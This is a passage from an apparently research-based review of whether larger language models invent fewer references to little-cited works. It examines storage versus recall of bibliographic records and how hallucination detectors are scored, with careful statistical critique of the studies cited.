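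Subtracting these shares from 100% would overstate the fabrication rate, because Zhao and colleagues could not automatically classify 36% to 61% of the references. When they checked 35 of the unclassified references by hand, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained unclear. They also point out that their design cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between commercial and open models.

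Two smaller studies add little evidence about model size. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) covers life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental impact. Models with more parameters generally invented fewer citations, and expert reviewers found no invented citations from several developers' models. But there were so few citations that the true rate for those models could still be nearly 10%. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) tested four systems, including two generations of ChatGPT, on 36 documents, about nine per system. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims. With so few documents per system, the study is better evidence about prompts than about model generations.

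### What else changes with size

Training text is the hardest factor to separate from size. Developers often train larger models on more text, and newer models on text that extends to a later date. Either difference can make a paper appear more often in the training text, regardless of the number of parameters. Topaz and colleagues give this as a possible reason why newer models did better in their audit.

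Post-training can also change between models in the same family, which may be why Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, regardless of any change in size.

Models also differ in how many references they give and how often they decline, and either difference can lower the fabrication rate even if the model knows no more. Haiku 4.5, for instance, declined in 14.9% of responses in the audit by Topaz and colleagues. It is safer to compare the number of real references too, such as the 101 from GPT-3.5 and the 340 from GPT-4.

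Search can distort a comparison in either direction. When Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together, GPT-5's fabrication rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%, while most of the other models changed by less than one percentage point. They used a third-party service, so these settings may not match the search tools in the developers' own products. Because of the rise, GPT-5's pooled rate of 50.9% still overstates how often it fabricated from memory in this test.

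| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else differs or may differ | Evidence about size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Walters and Wilder) | Developer, topics, prompts | Training text, post-training, number of references | Almost none, since the sizes are unpublished |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 (Naser) | Developer, topics, prompts | Training text, post-training | None, but it shows that newer models can do worse |
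| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini (Naser) | Developer, generation, prompts | Post-training, share of references picked from a list | Weak |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (Naser; Topaz and colleagues) | Developer, generation, prompts | Training text, post-training | Moderate, since two audits agree |
| Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters (Naboulsi) | Post-training recipe, prompts | Details of pretraining | Good, but only one pair |
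| 16 models in four families (Smith and colleagues) | Topics, prompts, number of references requested | Training text and post-training within each family | Good, with the same direction in every family |

None of these studies trained models that differed only in size and then asked them for references. In the experiments with invented biographies, where only size varied, larger models stored proportionally more facts. This result and the agreement among sibling models make it likely that parameter count itself accounts for part of the decline in fabrication. How much is unknown, because nobody has measured the contribution of the other factors separately.

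### The largest models

Most audits cover smaller or cheaper models. Naser deliberately left out the largest ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and says his conclusions apply to small and mid-tier models. The audit by Topaz and colleagues is an exception and includes models released as late as May 2026. Its five models from 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 test passages came from papers whose original reference was fabricated, and some of those passages may have had no obvious real paper to cite.

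GPT-5.5 gave a verifiable reference in 75.8% of its responses, but only 48.1% of its responses were correct in every field the researchers checked. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references almost equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Counting only fabricated references would therefore hide most of the difference between the two models. Anthropic does not publish their sizes, so the difference may come from size, training or both.

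A model's fabrication rate can also change while its parameters stay the same. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5, without search, suggested 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, once with a low setting for how much reasoning it wrote before answering and once with a high one. More of its references were verifiable at the high setting. So at the low setting, GPT-5.5 was inventing references even though its parameters could support a better answer.

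## Why large models still misstate little-cited works

A large model may misstate a little-cited work because training never stored the record, or stored only part of it, such as the title and first author. The model may also have stored the whole record but fail to recall it when a user asks. GPT-5.5 gave more verifiable references after longer reasoning with the same parameters, so a wrong reference does not prove that the model lacks the right one. Greater size should help most with records that training never stored, and may help less with failures of recall.

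### Telling the possibilities apart

A single wrong answer looks the same in all these cases, but the model's answers should differ between cases when researchers repeat the request, add a cue or let the model reason first.

Suppose a user gives the title of the made-up paper on swifts by Hollis and Dvorak and asks who wrote it. The model assigns a probability of 30% to "Okafor" and 20% to "Hollis", with the rest spread over many other names. If the software always picks the most probable name, the answer is wrong every time. If it draws names at random according to their probabilities, the chance that "Hollis" turns up at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A model that had stored nothing about the paper might give "Hollis" a probability of 0.1%, and eight attempts would then produce the name less than 1% of the time.

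A cue helps in a similar way. Once "Hollis" is in the text, a model that has stored the record gives nearly all the probability for the next name to "Dvorak", while a model that hasn't stored it spreads the probability over everyone who has published with Hollis.

| State of the record | Repeated attempts | First part of the answer as a cue | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored | Wrong answers that keep changing | The rest is still a guess | Little gain, unless the model can work out the answer |
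| Stored in part | Some fields stay right while others change | Helps only with the stored fields | Little gain for the missing fields |
| Stored but not recalled | The right answer turns up now and then | The model completes the answer | The right answer turns up much more often |

These signs are less clear for details that a model can guess. If most papers on a topic appeared within ten years, a guess at the year will be right about one time in ten, but a guess at four coauthors will almost never be right.

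### Five fields checked separately

Most audits judge a reference as a whole, which hides cases where a model has memorized only part of it. Chen and colleagues checked the title, author list, venue, year and DOI separately. They asked nine models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 topics, in eight citation styles, and collected about 108,000 references. A program compared each reference with a public index of scholarly works, and a model with web search re-examined those that did not fully match. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

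The nine models include two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how often each got a field right when the prompt asked for fifteen references.

| Field | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 29.1% | 40.2% |
| Year | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| Venue | 23.0% | 38.6% |
| DOI | 20.0% | 53.5% |
| Author list | 7.1% | 13.1% |
| All five | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The share of fully correct references nearly tripled with the larger model, but 92% of its references still contained an error. In all nine models, the author list was wrong more often than any other part of the reference.

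The largest gain, for DOIs, is doubtful. The larger model got more DOIs right than titles, so at least 13% of its references must have combined a correct DOI with a wrong title. A model has almost no basis for guessing a DOI, so the check may have accepted some DOIs because they led to a real paper, even if it was a different one.

The other figures suggest that models often remember part of a record. At least 32% of the larger model's references had the right title but an error elsewhere. If the five fields failed independently, multiplying their accuracy rates would give only 0.4% fully correct references, but the actual figure was 8%. The model evidently recalls some works almost completely and others only partly. It seems to learn the author list last, since 61% of the references with a correct author list were correct in every field.

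The length of author lists is one likely reason. A model that recalled each of five authors 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only 33% of the time. Web search does not fully solve this. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their models the title and first author of each paper, and the models usually searched the web. For little-cited papers, accuracy on authors was 89.6% when only the first author's surname had to match, and 77.0% when every surname did. Across all papers, when a model passed the first test but failed the stricter one, the most common reason was that it had found the right paper but shortened the author list.

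The models did best on the first two references in a list. We would expect this if a model begins with the works it has stored best, but also if it has stored the later works and cannot recall them, so we can't tell from the order of errors which explanation is right.

All 50 topics are in computer science, and none of the nine models has more than 32 billion parameters. Larger models may well do better on authors, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the audit by Topaz and colleagues.

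### How partial memory produces a hybrid reference

A model may learn a topic's familiar authors, journals and title phrases without learning which of them belong together. In that case, it writes the parts it can recall and fills in the rest with likely details.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It cited a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The journal, the opening of the title and some of the authors' names come from different real works, while the rest of the title and the numbers are invented. The page range, 1–10, is a natural guess for the first article in an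 issue.

Niimi also analyzed the 100 computer science references from the earlier GPT-4.1 study, checking each part of the reference separately. GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than venues and page numbers, which suggests that models store a record in stages. The sample record in the prompt was dated 2023, which is a more likely cause of the model's errors in publication years than Niimi's explanation that it had hardly learned the years at all. In Chen and colleagues' data, models got years right about as often as titles.

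Models can also produce a hybrid reference when they have stored the correct record. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent facts suppress the recall of related but rarer ones. In the swift example, a model might have stored the link between the title and Hollis but still write "Okafor", because Okafor appears more often in text about city birds. A hybrid reference is therefore evidence that the model has stored something relevant, but we can't tell from it how much the model has stored.

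### Recognizing a name without recalling a paper

Partial memory explains how a model fills the gaps in a reference, but not why it answers at all. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced one possible cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognizable concept, and strengthened or weakened them to see how the output changed.

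"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activated the familiarity features and the model answered. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model declined. When they artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

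The researchers also asked the model to name a paper by each of two people. It declined for Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. For Andrej Karpathy, a prominent one, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Familiarity features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. Recognizing the name had apparently been enough to override the model's default of declining. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess. A full reference listing Karpathy as an author of that paper would be a hybrid of a real title and a wrong author.

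This evidence comes from a few prompts and one model that is several generations old. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change the output, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They say the features they found are only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy example also doesn't show that his papers were missing from the model's parameters. Some are well known, so the model may have stored one and failed to recall it.

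If other models work this way, making them larger could have mixed effects. A larger model learns more papers, but it also recognizes more names, including those of researchers whose papers it barely knows. The Anthropic researchers did not compare models of different sizes, so we don't know which effect is stronger.

### Testing storage and recall separately

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate storage from recall. It tested 13 models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model eight attempts at every question.

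To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If it succeeded in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task, they counted the fact as stored. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two were in the usual direction (where did the band Oasis play its first gig?) and two were in reverse (which band played its first gig there?). A model had to get all four right more than half the time.

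The table shows results without reasoning for six of the models. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Facts stored | Facts stored and recalled | Share of stored facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |
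| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 74% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all these facts and that recall is now the main problem. They add that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better. However, the last column suggests that size does help recall, since the share of stored facts that the model could recall rose from 6% to 47% within the Gemma family. This improvement is more striking because the facts that the smallest model had stored were presumably the easiest to recall.

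Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it must answer all four questions correctly to pass the recall test. The passages might also give away some answers, though this seems to have been uncommon, since the smallest Gemma model completed few of the same passages correctly.

The results for rare facts are the most relevant to little-cited works. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, and it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Rarity therefore affected this model's recall much more than its storage.

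Little-cited papers are probably harder for models to store. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have stored, and developers tend to include Wikipedia in training data, even its rarely viewed pages. A paper with three citations may appear in only a handful of documents. We therefore can't use the 95–98% figure to estimate how many bibliographic records a model has stored.

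Lu and colleagues found that a model apparently stores the two directions of a fact separately. On the reverse questions, GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts, compared with 82.9% in the usual direction. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder for any model. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the connection in both directions but have trouble producing it in one. The multiple-choice results can't settle the disagreement, because a model can sometimes pick the right option by ruling out the others.

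### A cue of one token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller cue than a whole passage. They began the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English general-knowledge questions. Their main results exclude single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer.

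The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the improvement did not come from starting the reply alone. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right token had ranked second to fifth among the model's choices, and less than a third where it had ranked below the top thousand.

A correct first token also gives away information, because the first few letters of a surname leave a model fewer names to choose from. To allow for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and had been about equally probable. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, even when they would not have chosen those tokens themselves. Most of the errors that the cue corrected also disappeared in some attempts when the models reasoned before answering.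 Both results suggest that many of the answers were stored.

Users cannot easily use this, because the cue comes from the correct answer. When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the answer, accuracy hardly improved, because the models ranked their own wrong beginnings higher.

Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them, 40–50% in 13 of the 16 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Errors that a cue can correct therefore seem to decline with size at about the same rate as other errors, and neither kind disappears. Sok and colleagues did not test references, where the problem could be worse because a model has to begin the title, the venue and each author's name correctly, rather than just one short answer.

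### Longer reasoning and further training

Calderon and colleagues found that when models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions required no chain of deductions, so reasoning probably helped by bringing up related material that served as a cue. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

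Extra chances to guess cannot explain all of this. In most of the models trained to reason, correct answers also became more consistent across the eight attempts. The three larger Gemma models, which were only told to think step by step, answered more questions correctly at least once but gave correct answers less reliably.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning let models give correct answers they could almost never reach without it. But when a model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false. If the same happens with references, one wrongly recalled coauthor could lead a model to cite a paper that doesn't exist.

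Training can improve recall without adding facts. *Beyond Reasoning*, a 2026 study, used reinforcement learning to reward a model's occasional correct answers until it gave them regularly. This can work only for facts the model already sometimes gets right. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also reports gains from this kind of training, and finds that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could.

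Other training makes recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning cut a model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8% but hardly changed its accuracy on multiple-choice versions. The model had apparently kept many of the facts but could no longer produce them without answer choices.

This may be relevant to three of Chen and colleagues' models, which were trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, a process called distillation. When asked for fifteen references, the distilled version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 0.4% fully correct, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary version. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%, although the distilled model's author lists were slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation favors reasoning over memory. They did not test whether the records were gone or just harder to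 recall. The prompt also required a fixed data format, which may have stopped these models from reasoning before they answered.

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve recall directly. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they identified small groups of neurons, the network's individual units, that were more active when a particular field was wrong. Switching off the group for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the group for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons lowered both. Switching off neurons adds no information to the model, so the gains seem to be evidence of a recall failure. However, each test covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to about six references. The gains may also have come from the model switching to better-known works. Switching off the group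 for venues made venues less accurate.

### How much greater size could help

The share of records a model can give correctly is the share it has stored multiplied by the share of those it can recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the Wikipedia facts and recalled 74% of those without reasoning. Storing the rest would add one or two percentage points at the same rate of recall, while recalling everything it had stored would add 26.

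None of these studies measured what share of little-cited papers a model has stored, or what share of those it can recall. Suppose a model has stored 30% of them and can recall half of what it stored. It would get 15% right. A larger model that had stored 60% would get 30% right if it also recalled half, and more if size improved recall too, as it did in the Gemma family. But if recall stayed at half, even a model that had stored every paper would get half of them wrong.

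Researchers could measure both shares by adapting Calderon and colleagues' test. They would give a model a passage from a real article that cites a little-known work, stop just before the reference, and check whether the model completed the reference correctly. They would then ask the model for the same work without the passage.

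## Are larger models' errors harder for automatic detectors to find?

Even the largest models misstate little-cited works, so users need a way to find the faulty references. They can look each one up in a database. There are also detectors that need no database and estimate whether a statement is false using only the model's answers or its internal activity. In one controlled experiment, such detectors scored worse as the models got larger, and the researchers concluded that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

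Larger models' errors could be harder to detect because there are fewer of them, so a detector has to pick a few false statements out of many true ones. This rarity alone does not make any individual error harder to recognize. The errors could also be more plausible and look more like the model's true statements.

### Training on a knowledge graph

Hron, Culp and colleagues ran the experiment at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The made-up paper on swifts might appear as ("Nest-site fidelity in urban swifts", author, Hollis).

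The researchers trained models only on these triples. They gave a model a subject and a relation and had it supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the training data listed no such object for that pair. Because the researchers knew exactly which facts were in the training data, they could separate facts a model had failed to memorize from facts it was never trained on.

The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The smaller dataset contained about 6.5 million triples and the larger one about 65 million. Each triple appeared once in every pass through the data.

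On the smaller dataset, the largest and longest-trained model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time for facts it had seen. Always picking the most probable token, instead of drawing one at random, reduced this to about 1.5%. But many questions had several right answers, such as the names of a paper's authors, and the model gave fewer of them with this method.

Reaching such low rates took a lot of computation. Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to the lowest rate possible for their size, and the best ones were about ten times larger than standard guidelines recommend for that amount of text. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts outside its training data, and training for longer could make this worse.

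Models trained on the tenfold larger dataset made more errors than models of the same size trained for the same number of passes on the smaller one. This supports the storage view, because each fact appeared equally often in training and only the number of facts to store differed.

### Lower scores for the detectors of better models

Hron and colleagues trained separate detectors for each language model. They had each model answer every question in its training data five times, then used 90% of the answers to train a detector, 5% to tune it and 5% to test it. Their strongest detectors were copies of the language model with all parameters retrained to judge whether an answer was a hallucination, so a larger model got a larger detector.

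Detection accuracy, the share of answers that a detector classifies correctly, rose as the models grew. The researchers warn that this is misleading, because if a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

They preferred AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Flagging more answers raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUC-PR is the average precision over all levels of recall.

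Detectors scored lowest on the largest models and highest on the smallest. Hron and colleagues concluded that larger models hallucinate less, but that their remaining hallucinations are harder to detect.

### How rarity lowers the score

AUC-PR depends on the share of hallucinations among the answers, although Hron and colleagues say it does not. A detector that gives answers random scores has an AUC-PR equal to the share of answers that are wrong. Its AUC-PR would be 0.50 on a model that is wrong half the time and 0.05 on a model that is wrong 5% of the time, even though the detector is equally useless on both.

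Good detectors also lose precision when errors are rare. Let b be the base rate, c the share of errors that a detector catches, and f the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a detector always catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. The table shows its results on 10,000 answers as errors become rarer.

| Base rate | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Precision | AUC-PR | AUC-PR of a random detector |
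|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 1.5% | 120 | 493 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.015 |

The fifth column assumes that f equals c raised to the power 13.4 however strict or lenient the detector is, which makes f 5% when c is 80%. The detector is equally good at telling an error from a correct answer in every row, but its AUC-PR falls from 0.95 to 0.72.

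All this holds only if errors are the positive class, the class the detector is supposed to find. Hron and colleagues never say so explicitly, but they describe AUC-PR as a measure of how well a detector catches hallucinations. Their results also suggest this. If correct answers were the positive class, a random detector would score 0.95 on a model that is right 95% of the time, so scores would tend to rise as models improved.

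The researchers write, when discussing the experiment's limitations, that the varying share of hallucinations had "a strong effect" on the detectors and that they did not try to correct for it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that AUC-PR is unaffected.

The detectors may also have done worse because errors were rarer, which left fewer examples to learn from. A million answers from a model that is wrong half the time contain 500,000 errors, while a million from a model that is wrong 5% of the time contain only 50,000. This could make errors harder to detect even if they are no more plausible.

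The largest models' errors may still be harder to recognize, since AUC-PR may have fallen by more than the rarity of errors can explain. But the experiment does not show this.

### What a balanced comparison would need

To test whether larger models' errors are themselves harder to recognize, researchers would need to train and test the detectors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model. They would also need the same detector for every model, or at least detectors of equal size. Ideally, the questions would be equally obscure too. A larger model has already learned the better-known facts, so its errors concern rarer ones, and a detector may do worse on rare facts regardless of which model answered.

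Hron and colleagues' two datasets allow a partial check. A large model trained on the larger dataset may be wrong about as often as a small model trained on the smaller one, in which case comparing their detectors would hold the error rate roughly constant. They do not discuss such pairs.

Another option is to use ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the table above, the detector has a ROC AUC of 0.93 in every row.

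### Asking the model who wrote it

Agrawal and colleagues tested detectors on references and scored them by ROC AUC. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact phrase returned no results. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

For their consistency test, they asked the same model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the work. The model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped, and the average overlap was the score. They compared this with asking the model directly whether the work exists, using three wordings, ten times each. The score for these direct questions was the share of yes answers.

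| Model | Invented titles | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Good with both methods: ROC AUC 0.878 for consistency and up to 0.887 for a direct question |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% | Consistency beat the direct questions |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | Consistency beat the direct questions |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 68.3% | Ineffective, and the worst of the six |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Ineffective, though consistency did best |
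| Llama 2, 13 billion | 76.7% | Ineffective, though a direct question did best |

Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model. The middle-sized Llama 2 model invented more titles than the smallest, although larger models within a family usually invented fewer.

Agrawal and colleagues report that detection generally improved with model size, while Hron and colleagues found the opposite. The detector grew with the model in both studies, because Agrawal's team had each model check its own titles and Hron's team built its best detectors from the models themselves. Detector size therefore can't explain the disagreement. The choice of measure might explain it, because ROC AUC does not fall when errors become rarer.

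The studies also covered different errors. Hron and colleagues tested detectors on facts that the models had seen in training, whereas an invented title has no true record to recall. Agrawal and colleagues' comparison removes the effect of rarity from the score but doesn't use the same detector throughout. Their results therefore don't show that a larger model's inventions are easier for an outsider to recognize, because the larger model may just be a better judge.

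### Inventions that the model repeats

The consistency test works only if the model gives different answers about invented works. If it attributes a nonexistent paper to the same wrong authors in 30% of attempts, the chance that it names them three times in a row is 0.3³, or about 3%. If it does so in 90% of attempts, the chance rises to 73%, and the test will usually accept the paper as real.

Agrawal and colleagues found examples of this. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three attempts attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" and in two of three attempts attributed it to John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

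Each of these invented titles resembles a well-known work so closely that the model gives that work's authors. A larger model has memorized more real works, so it might make this mistake more often. But it has also memorized who wrote more of them, which makes real works easier to tell from invented ones.

Both effects may be present in the samples that Agrawal and colleagues published, which contain 30 real and 30 invented titles from each of two models. The table gives the number of titles with an average overlap of at least one half.

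| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real titles with consistent authors | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Invented titles with consistent authors | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

GPT-4 gave consistent authors for more of the real works and more of the invented references, including "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", which closely resembles a real title. The samples are balanced but too small for these differences to mean much.

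The test also rejects some real works. GPT-4 gave inconsistent authors for nine of the 30 real titles, including "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization". A real title will fail the test if the model can produce it but not its authors, which should happen most often with little-cited works. Hron and colleagues mention a related 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues, whose models could usually predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but not on long-tail questions.

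*SAC3* (2023) proposes comparing a model's answers across rephrased questions and with a second model's answers, because a model can be consistently wrong. This should help when only one model makes the error. It may not help with the operations research title, since a second model that has learned about the real textbook could easily give the same two authors.

### Reading a model's internal activity

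A model's internal activity may reveal errors that its answers do not. Chen and colleagues fed each reference written by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 back into the model and recorded its activity at every layer while it processed a single field, such as the title or the author list. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in this activity, to predict whether the field was correct.

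The probes were trained and tested on equal numbers of right and wrong fields, so the rarity of errors could not affect the results. The training and test sets also covered different topics, so a probe could not succeed just by learning which topics the model knew well.

Probes did well when tested on the same reference field they were trained on, such as author or title, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. When Chen and colleagues used a probe trained on one field to judge another, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. So a probe trained to recognize wrong authors is almost no help in recognizing an invented title, and a detector for whole references would need a separate probe for each field.

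This separation may be particular to Qwen2.5. In Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters), probes also worked well within a field, but they transferred noticeably better between fields. Naboulsi's classifier for an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well (89%) as the probes for Qwen2.5, but the two studies defined errors differently, so we can't infer an effect of size from them.

Some of the probes may be detecting something other than a failure of memory. The year probe worked best at the second of 64 layers (AUC 0.83) and gradually worse in deeper layers, where more complex processing takes place. It may have learned that certain years, perhaps recent ones, are more often wrong. The author probe worked best at layer 46 (AUC 0.935), which is more consistent with a signal that depends on what the model recalls about the paper.

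The probes also treat every wrong field as an error, including a wrong year in a reference to a real paper. Their scores therefore don't measure how well they would separate fabricated references from references to real papers with metadata errors.

### Do errors compound faster in larger models?

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) cites a 2025 study by Simhi and colleagues in which models stated falsehoods with high certainty even though they knew the correct facts. Chakrabarti also argues that larger models are less reliable because one error leads more strongly to the next, and that detectors based on a model's own uncertainty miss many of the later errors.

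The study covers 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote long factual texts, such as biographies, from memory. A Claude model, usually with web search, split the texts into claims and marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start to the end of a text.

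As models get larger, errors at the start of a text fall up to sevenfold, while "knowledge degradation", the relative rise in the error rate from start to end, grows up to 39-fold. A linear fit for the Qwen3 biographies shows where this increase comes from. The end rates below are the start rates plus the fitted rise.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
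|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 90.4% | 93.1% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1.7 billion | 82.5% | 89.6% | 7.1 | 9% |
| 4 billion | 56.6% | 80.9% | 24.3 | 43% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% | 58.3% | 17.7 | 44% |
| 14 billion | 21.7% | 36.9% | 15.2 | 70% |
| 32 billion | 20.3% | 42.6% | 22.3 | 110% |

The relative rise in errors grows with model size largely because the starting error rate shrinks. From 4 billion parameters upward, the rise in percentage points shows no steady trend. The smallest model also starts at 90.4%, so its rate cannot rise by more than 11% in relative terms. The 32-billion-parameter model ends with a higher error rate than the 14-billion one, but that rate is still less than half the smallest model's starting rate.

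Chakrabarti also reports a fit in log-odds, which have no such ceiling. In the Qwen3 family, the effect of position is stronger in the largest model than in the smallest, although nearly all of the increase occurs by 4 billion parameters. In the biographies generated by the other two families, it is weaker in the largest model than in the smallest.

The evidence that errors lead to further errors has the same problem. Among texts with both supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model got a claim wrong 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The ratio of the second figure to the first rises from 1.08 to 1.71, which is what Chakrabarti means by faster compounding. But the chance of an error after another error falls from 80% to 50%.

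Models may also begin with what they know best, which would make later claims worse even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti tried to rule this out by having a larger model follow the text as a smaller model wrote it. Where the two models disagreed strongly about the next token, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to favor tokens on which their disagreement was close to average. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the text by 35–74%. The result suggests that early choices affect later ones, but the samples were small (20 to 86 texts per model) and the figures are for the best of several settings, chosen afterwards.

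### Does the compounding study bear on detection or references?

The evidence about detectors comes from semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when researchers repeat a request. High entropy is a warning sign of error. Chakrabarti found that entropy was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another error than for the first error in a text. A detector that relies on disagreement between answers would therefore flag these later errors less strongly.

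Entropy on these first errors also fell with size, from 0.365 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.255 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore make more confident errors, but this doesn't show that the errors are harder to detect, because Chakrabarti reports entropy only for unsupported claims. If entropy fell just as much for supported claims, a detector would separate the two as well as before. Chakrabarti says the study does not compare detectors directly.

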